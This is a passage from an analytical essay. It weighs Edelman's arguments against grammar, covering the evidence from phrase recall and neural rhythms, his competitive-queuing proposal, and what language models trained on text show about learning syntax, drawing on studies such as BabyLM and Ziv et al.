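Edelman treats the evidence that sentences contain phrases as relatively uncontroversial. In 1965 Neal Johnson found that people who had memorised sentences made more errors at the boundaries between phrases, and the most at the boundaries that linguists place highest in the syntactic tree. But in *Phrases vs meaning in the immediate recall of sentences*, Townsend and Saltz gave 25 people sentences of different structures to recall and found that errors did not always peak at phrase boundaries. They judged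 meaning a better unit of recall than the phrase.

In the other experiment Edelman cites, from 2016, Nai Ding and colleagues played people four-word sentences such as "dry fur rubs skin", with no pauses, at a steady rate of about four words a second. Each pair of words made a phrase, so phrases came about twice a second and sentences about once. The listeners' brain activity had rhythms at all three rates, although nothing in the sound marked where a phrase or sentence began. English speakers who listened to Mandarin showed only the fastest rhythm, that of the syllables.

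However, the slower rhythms need not come from phrases. In these sentences every second word is a noun and every fourth is a verb, so these kinds of words also recur at the rates of phrases and sentences. In *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension*, Frank and Yang (2018) represented each word by a list of numbers calculated from the contexts where it appears in a large body of text. They never combined the words into phrases, yet the sequence of numbers had nearly the same rhythms as the brain recordings. They noted that this does not rule out phrase structure.

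In *Hierarchy, Not Lexical Regularity, Modulates Low-Frequency Neural Synchrony During Language Comprehension*, Lo and Tung then separated the two explanations by reversing the phrases, which kept a regular pattern of word types but destroyed the structure. The slower rhythms disappeared. This is good evidence that listeners group words and that word types alone do not produce the effect.

But grouping words does not require a grammar in Chomsky's sense. Jin, Lu and Ding (2020), in *Low-frequency neural activity reflects rule-based chunking during speech listening*, asked people to pair up spoken words by an arbitrary rule, such as whether their meanings were similar or dissimilar. A rhythm appeared in the listeners' neural activity at the rate of the pairs and depended on which rule they followed. So the brain response that Ding found for phrases may reflect a general ability to group things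 in sequence, as a usage-based linguist would expect.

Overall, the evidence counts much more strongly against elaborate hidden structure than against the existence of any grammar. Some linguists have therefore settled on a smaller grammar. In *The simpler syntax hypothesis*, Culicover and Jackendoff use meaning to explain much of what others explain by syntax. *An experimental approach to linguistic representation* reaches a similar view from experiments on structural priming, the tendency of speakers to repeat sentence structures they have just heard or used. It concludes that people have a single, shallow level of syntax, connected to meaning and sound. Edelman rejects compromises that keep grammar, but his evidence does not rule out a smaller grammar of this kind.

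### Edelman's verdict on his own programs

Edelman writes that attempts to learn a language from realistic data either fail on larger samples or barely outperform models that predict each word from the few before it. Researchers, he says, tell themselves that this is fine because rival programs do worse or because their own program reproduces some features of human behaviour. He calls this attitude the "soft bigotry of reduced expectations", a phrase he borrows from a speechwriter to George W. Bush. He says it characterised some of his own work, naming the papers on ADIOS and U-MILA, and adds that his co-authors may not agree.

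The criticism is fair to ADIOS, whose good results on real text came mostly from air-travel requests. It is somewhat harsh on U-MILA, because people rated its sentences far above those of a three-word model, although U-MILA was worse at predicting the next word. Edelman blames the programs' weak results on the assumption that there is a grammar to find, and predicts that every attempt will fail while researchers keep that assumption. But a program could also fail because it had too little text or a poor learning method, and the experiments with ADIOS and U-MILA cannot distinguish between these explanations.

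### Language as a skill

In place of grammar, Edelman proposes that knowing a language means having a set of skills for influencing other people's actions and thoughts, and one's own. Suppose someone at dinner looks at an open window, shivers and says "Bit cold", and a guest gets up to close it. The words are not a full sentence and do not contain the request, so the guest works it out from the glance, the shiver and the situation. Edelman therefore wants researchers to study conversation instead of isolated sentences, because people in conversation use speech, gesture and gaze together and adjust to each other as they go.

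Such an account still has to explain why speakers avoid "green three books". Edelman quotes the linguist Geoffrey Sampson, who compares a language to paths across open grassland. Some are well trodden and some barely visible, but no fence stops anyone from walking elsewhere. In this comparison, "green three books" is a route that nobody takes. But most people have never heard "three purple accordions" either, and they accept it at once. A learner must therefore extend some paths and not others, and the comparison does not explain how.

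Edelman finds that the grassland comparison makes speech seem too free. He thinks the brain constrains speech more in the way that tracks constrain trains in a railway yard. This brings him closer to grammar than he admits, because a network of tracks that permits some sequences and excludes others is a simple kind of grammar. He has given up only the claim that such a network defines exactly the sentences of a language, regardless of the situation in which people use them.

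### Competitive queuing

Edelman favours competitive queuing as the mechanism for producing speech. When a speaker is about to say "look at the kitty", all the parts of the plan are active at once, but to different degrees. For example, "look" might have a strength of 0.9, "at" 0.7, "the" 0.5 and "kitty" 0.3. The parts compete, the strongest wins, and the speaker says "look". The winner is then suppressed, which leaves "at" as the strongest, and the process repeats until no parts are left.

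Word order thus comes from differences in strength, without a rule about which kind of word follows which. The items compete again at every step, so events outside the speaker's plan can affect the outcome. If the kitty runs off after the speaker says "look at", another continuation may gain strength and win. Edelman expects many of the competing items to be set phrases or constructions with slots rather than single words. These larger units would help with a sentence such as "the dog saw the kitty", in which a speaker needs "the" again soon after suppressing it.

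None of this explains how each item gets the right strength. For a sentence, that is most of the problem that grammar was supposed to solve. Edelman describes two models that partly address it. One, by Jason Bohland and colleagues, uses competitive queuing to produce the sounds of single words, but not sentences. It also doesn't learn, because its designers set the strengths of its connections by hand.

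The other model, a translation program that Edelman built with Solan in 2009, does handle sentences. It uses ADIOS to learn a network of patterns for each of two languages. An input sentence activates patterns in one network, these activate patterns in the other, and the program ranks the competing translations. So Edelman kept using the patterns that ADIOS finds after he stopped regarding them as a grammar. But the program turns text into text, with no conversation, gesture or purpose, and he reports no scores for it in the chapter.

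The proposal is still a research programme. Edelman suggests that the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select and sequence actions, could carry out the competition, and that the hippocampus, which supports memory and navigation, could help people learn constructions. He says a real model must specify the circuits and synapses involved, and he does not yet have one. It is also unclear how to score such a model. Precision and recall require a judgment about which sentences are correct, and he considers perplexity too detached from real use. Recordings of natural conversation are scarce, and because each conversation depends on what its speakers already know about one another, he expects researchers to need case studies as well as large datasets.

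## What language models trained on text show

Edelman published his case against grammar in 2019, the year OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model that could write several fluent paragraphs on a topic. Much larger models of the same kind now hold conversations. Like ADIOS, they learn from raw text, so they are a far stronger test than Edelman's own programs of how much language a learner can pick up that way.

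### Patterns and weights

ADIOS stores what it learns as patterns, such as "took the ___ to", which a person can read and turn into rules. A language model stores what it learns in weights, the numbers it uses to predict the next word from the words so far. Large models have billions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule of English.

During training, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the training program calculates the error from the probability given to the actual next word. If that word is "film" and the model gave it a probability of 1/8, the error is the base-2 logarithm of 8, which is 3 bits. At a probability of 1/2, the error would be 1 bit. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made "film" more probable. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average error, so this procedure directly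 lowers the model's perplexity on its training text. ADIOS looked for significant patterns instead, and its perplexity was a by-product.

A language model also represents each word by a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. These lists play the same role as equivalence classes in ADIOS, except that similarity is a matter of degree. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, stresses another advance, attention, which lets a prediction draw on words far back in the text. In a story that ChatGPT wrote about a colony of ants, the name "Alex" reappears dozens of words after its previous mention. A model that uses only the last few words could not have retrieved the name.

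Researchers can look for traces of a grammar in a language model, though they cannot read one directly from its weights. Piantadosi cites work by Christopher Manning and colleagues, who found tree structures inside trained models that strongly resemble the trees people draw for sentences. ADIOS did badly when Cramer compared its brackets with such trees. The two results are not directly comparable, because ADIOS had to propose the brackets itself, while Manning's team searched for trees inside the network.

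Today's chat systems learn from text alone only in the first stage of training. Developers then adjust the weights using people's judgments of the systems' answers, and often train the systems on images as well. A conversation with ChatGPT is therefore poor evidence of what text alone can teach, and models that stopped after the first stage, such as GPT-2, are better evidence.

### Edelman's forecasts

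In his 2019 chapter, Edelman called the possibility of learning a grammar with decent coverage from realistic data "remote". He acknowledged that neural networks could transcribe speech as well as people, but thought such tasks were mostly irrelevant to how people use language, because they only map inputs to outputs. He wrote that networks could model behaviour only if behaviour were "one Google (or Watson) query after another". He considered programs that generated language middling at best, even on narrow topics.

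The last of these judgments was reasonable when he made it, but it became outdated faster than the others. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, recall a network that its makers praised in 2011 as surprisingly good, though its output would impress nobody now. It produced text such as "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests were incorporated".

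Edelman also cited a test, published by Denis Paperno and colleagues in 2016, in which a model reads a short passage and guesses a word missing from the final sentence. He liked the test because it requires using context but no formal logic, and he noted that the best models scored zero. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 guessed 86% of the words correctly after seeing a few solved examples. The earlier score was therefore due to the models of 2016 rather than a limit on what a system can learn by predicting words.

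This counts against one of Edelman's broader claims, that generating likely sequences of words is not a useful way to model language. That approach has been extremely useful in engineering. The remark about queries is also much weaker now. Piantadosi asked ChatGPT why "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is an interesting sentence, and then asked for ten others "like this". ChatGPT replied with sentences such as "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly", so it had used the earlier exchange to interpret "this". But neither success shows that a model can learn grammar from *realistic* data, since these systems are trained on far more words than any child hears.

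Edelman's later writing on AI is about consciousness. In *The Consciousness Revolutions* (2023), he describes consciousness as a kind of computation that could arise in machines, and he condemns building such machines in the title of a 2026 essay, *Conscious AI is Artificial Slavery*. Neither claim settles whether a language model has learned a language, so the links drawn here between language models and his early and late positions are inferred from his papers on language.

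### Piantadosi's case against Chomsky

Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, argues that language models have refuted Chomsky's approach. The models produce complex grammatical sentences even though nobody built Universal Grammar into them. On SyntaxGym, a collection of tests covering many of the constructions linguists study, a version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90%. Piantadosi concludes that a learner can discover hierarchical structure without having it built in, and that word prediction provides enough information to learn most of grammar.

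He goes further and says that a trained model is itself a theory of language. His analogy is a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared, and writes a formula that covers both:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

If measurements fit best when α is close to 0, they support the second theory, so fitting α is a way of choosing between theories. Training a language model is also a way of choosing between theories, but with billions of parameters it is hard to tell which theory was chosen.

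Chomsky objects that a system that can fit anything explains nothing. Futrell and Mahowald compare this to the complaint about Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that could reproduce almost any planetary path. Piantadosi answers that models which could all fit anything in principle perform very differently in practice. For example, earlier networks without attention learned less from text, so the success of later ones is evidence about which assumptions work. I think this is a good answer to the charge that the models explain nothing, but a weaker answer to the question of why human languages have the forms they do and not others, which matters a great deal to Chomsky.

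Piantadosi lists the 2005 ADIOS paper among the forerunners of learning from data, and he quotes Edelman's 2019 chapter on how little brain evidence supports elaborate syntax. The success of language models fits Edelman's earlier position better. The models show that a general learning method can extract a great deal of linguistic structure from raw text, which is what ADIOS was meant to show. They fit his later position more narrowly, because they produce sentences without an explicit list of rules.

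The weak point in the case is the amount of training text. Piantadosi concedes that models are trained on at least a few thousand times as much language as children hear. He cites evidence that models learn most of their syntax from the first 10 to 100 million words, and that they learn largely other things, such as facts about the world, in the rest of their training. He also predicted that minor changes to the models would let them learn from small amounts of data.

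### The BabyLM challenge

A competition called BabyLM soon tested that prediction. Its organisers, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, argue in *Bigger is not always better* (2025) that a model can refute a poverty-of-the-stimulus claim only if it has no crucial advantage over children. The obvious advantage is the quantity of text. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a typical American child hears fewer than 100 million words before adolescence. The content may matter too, because internet data could easily include linguistics textbooks that discuss the sentences researchers use as tests.

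In the first round in 2023, teams trained models on at most 100 million words of English. Some of the best models came within a few percentage points of human performance on tests of grammatical acceptability. This is the closest thing to a direct test of Edelman's forecast, and the results contradicted it. Nobody has extracted a written grammar from these models, but they make many of the distinctions that such a grammar was supposed to explain.

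The result also suggests that too little text and too weak a learning method explain the shortcomings of Edelman's own programs better than his explanation does. U-MILA learned from less than a thousandth of the text that BabyLM allows, and its method was much simpler than a neural network's. Edelman blamed the assumption that there is a grammar to find. He could point out that neural networks do not make that assumption either, at least not explicitly, but they learned grammatical form without the conversation and purpose that he wanted to put in its place.

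BabyLM does not show how children learn. Wilcox and colleagues say its training methods were often not cognitively plausible. The winning design, LTG-BERT, learns by filling in missing words from the context on both sides, whereas a listener must interpret a word before hearing what follows. The models also received text already divided into units, while children must find the words in a continuous stream of sound. The organisers doubt that this advantage matters much for syntax. They are more cautious about other languages, because every model in the competition learned English.

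### Sentences that models get wrong

A high average score can hide failures on rare constructions, which matter most to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) examined eight models. The smallest was trained on 8.6 million tokens, which they equate with ten months of a child's experience. The largest, a version of Llama, was trained on about 9 trillion tokens, or more than 800,000 years' worth.

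One test used sentences such as "I know which boys John met recently and is going to hug soon". Here "which boys" is the object of both "met" and "hug". Adding another object, as in "is going to hug you soon", makes the sentence ungrammatical. A model passed if it gave "soon" a higher probability than "you" after "hug". The researchers tested four models on 10,000 such pairs, and all four failed on the vast majority. They also failed on a related construction, "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon".

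Ziv and colleagues call their criterion extremely lenient, because a model can pass by any margin. But the criterion is also strict in one respect, because "you" is so common after "hug" that a model could have learned something about the construction and still favour "you". A fairer test would check whether "you" is less probable in a sentence that starts with "which boys" than in a matching sentence without that phrase. Futrell and Mahowald describe controls of this kind for simpler grammatical tests. The failures show that the models do not reliably follow the rule, but not that they have learned nothing about it.

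The other main test is harder to explain away. English speakers generally accept "Who did you say that Sue loves?" and "Who did you say loves Sue?", but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?" An earlier study of 11,308 utterances to children found only two questions like the first, thirteen like the second and none like the third. A child who simply avoided rare patterns would therefore have almost as much reason to avoid the first as the third.

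All eight models scored around chance, even when Ziv and colleagues compared the same verb with and without "that" before it to control for word frequency. They say it is unclear how to interpret the scores. Still, if trillions of words do not teach a model this distinction, children probably bring something to the task that the models lack. That could be innate grammar, but it could also be an understanding of what speakers mean or a general bias.

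Chomsky's yes/no questions remain a problem too. Ziv and colleagues cite experiments by Aditya Yedetore and colleagues, who trained networks on speech to children and found that the networks did not acquire the rule about the main clause. U-MILA scored well on such questions, but it only had to choose between two finished sentences. The results for islands, which U-MILA failed to handle, are more encouraging. Piantadosi cites studies in which GPT models did well on several types of island, so a learner can apparently discover at least some of these restrictions from words alone, though from far more words than a child hears.

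A model's failure to learn a rule is weaker evidence in this debate than a success would be, because it shows only that one learner, trained on one set of text, did not learn it. Piantadosi makes the same point when he calls current models a lower bound on what is possible. But his word "refute" is premature for the constructions that models still get wrong.

### Impossible languages

If language models could learn any pattern equally easily, they would not help explain why human languages avoid some patterns. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested whether they can by training GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of English that no community would speak. GPT-2 learned real English more easily, as measured by its perplexity during training.

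Ziv and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Italian, Russian and Hebrew, and got mixed results. When they reversed each sentence from a random point onwards, the altered English, Italian and Russian were harder to learn than the originals. But when they swapped the first and third words of every sentence, the altered version was easier to learn than the original in all four languages. Fully reversed Italian, Russian and Hebrew were also easier to learn than normal English.

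I give little weight to the comparison between reversed Hebrew and normal English. Perplexity depends on the vocabulary and the texts, so it can differ between two languages for reasons unrelated to their grammar. The result with swapped words is more troubling because it comes from a comparison within one language. Ziv and colleagues call inferences from such experiments particularly weak, and suggest that perplexity may be a poor measure of how easily a model learns. On present evidence, language models have some, but not all, of the biases needed to explain the shape of human languages.

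### Likely sentences and correct sentences

Other critics say that language models have the wrong kind of knowledge. In *Large Language Models and Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023), a reply to Piantadosi, Roni Katzir argues that the models fail every standard test of a theory of human language. One of his objections is that they represent how likely a sentence is, while people also know whether it is grammatical. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, about 64 times that of the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" (about 2⁻⁵⁵).

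Futrell and Mahowald reply that this comparison mixes grammar with word frequency, since "crustaceans" is a rare word. They recommend comparing sentences that differ only in grammar, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". According to the 2025 preprint of their article, GPT-2 gave the right verb the higher probability 100% of the time when the subject was plural and 79% of the time when it was singular. People produce the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time.

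Critics answer that people's slips reflect performance, not competence. More time helps people with nested clauses, but Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think it would help a model. That claim needs new tests, because many current systems can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Futrell and Mahowald argue that linguists infer people's competence from what they say and how they judge sentences, and could do the same for a network.

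Edelman also complained that competence is unobservable, but he took this as a reason to drop the idea of grammar, while Futrell and Mahowald keep it as a useful description of patterns in behaviour. They reject both the claim that language models are irrelevant to linguistics and the claim that the models make linguistic theory obsolete. They see the models as "working proofs of concept" for usage-based theories in which grammatical knowledge is a matter of degree. Edelman held a similar view when he and Waterfall were replacing strict grammars with probabilities. Futrell and Mahowald's view seems to me the most defensible reading of the evidence on grammatical form, though it leaves open which structures the models have learned.

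### Text without interaction

Edelman's late position is that knowing a language is a skill for influencing people. If so, a model could master grammatical form and still not know the language. Bunzeck, Zarrieß and colleagues make a similar objection from within usage-based linguistics in *No usage-based linguistics without language use* (2026). They accept that language models excel at finding patterns, and that this supports the view that language relies heavily on recurring, fixed patterns. But they think the models reveal very little about how people process language in use, because the models lack interaction. Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke had also objected in 2024 that training on text leaves out the interaction through which people learn.

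A child who says "more juice" finds out at once whether it worked, and can try again if a parent brings milk. A language model in its first stage of training doesn't use language to get anything done. It is trained on text that people wrote, and its only feedback is whether it predicted the next word.

The best reply is that the lack of interaction makes the models' success more impressive. Wilcox and colleagues list it among the models' disadvantages compared with children. If a model learns most grammatical distinctions without interaction, interaction is not necessary for learning them, even if it helps children learn them from less text. Piantadosi adds that text contains traces of the thinking behind it, so a good enough learner can recover some of that thinking by reading. He compares this to inferring the rules of the road from watching a driver.

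The comparison also shows the limit of the reply, since someone who has watched a great deal of traffic may know every rule and still be unable to drive. Chat systems do more than watch, because they answer questions and adjust to what a user has just said. But they acquired those abilities partly from human feedback, so their skill in conversation cannot show that text alone is enough. The feedback stage resembles what Edelman asked for, because the system produces an utterance and people's reactions change its later behaviour. The interaction is still limited, though, because the people giving feedback are judging an answer, whereas the parent and child both want something from the exchange.
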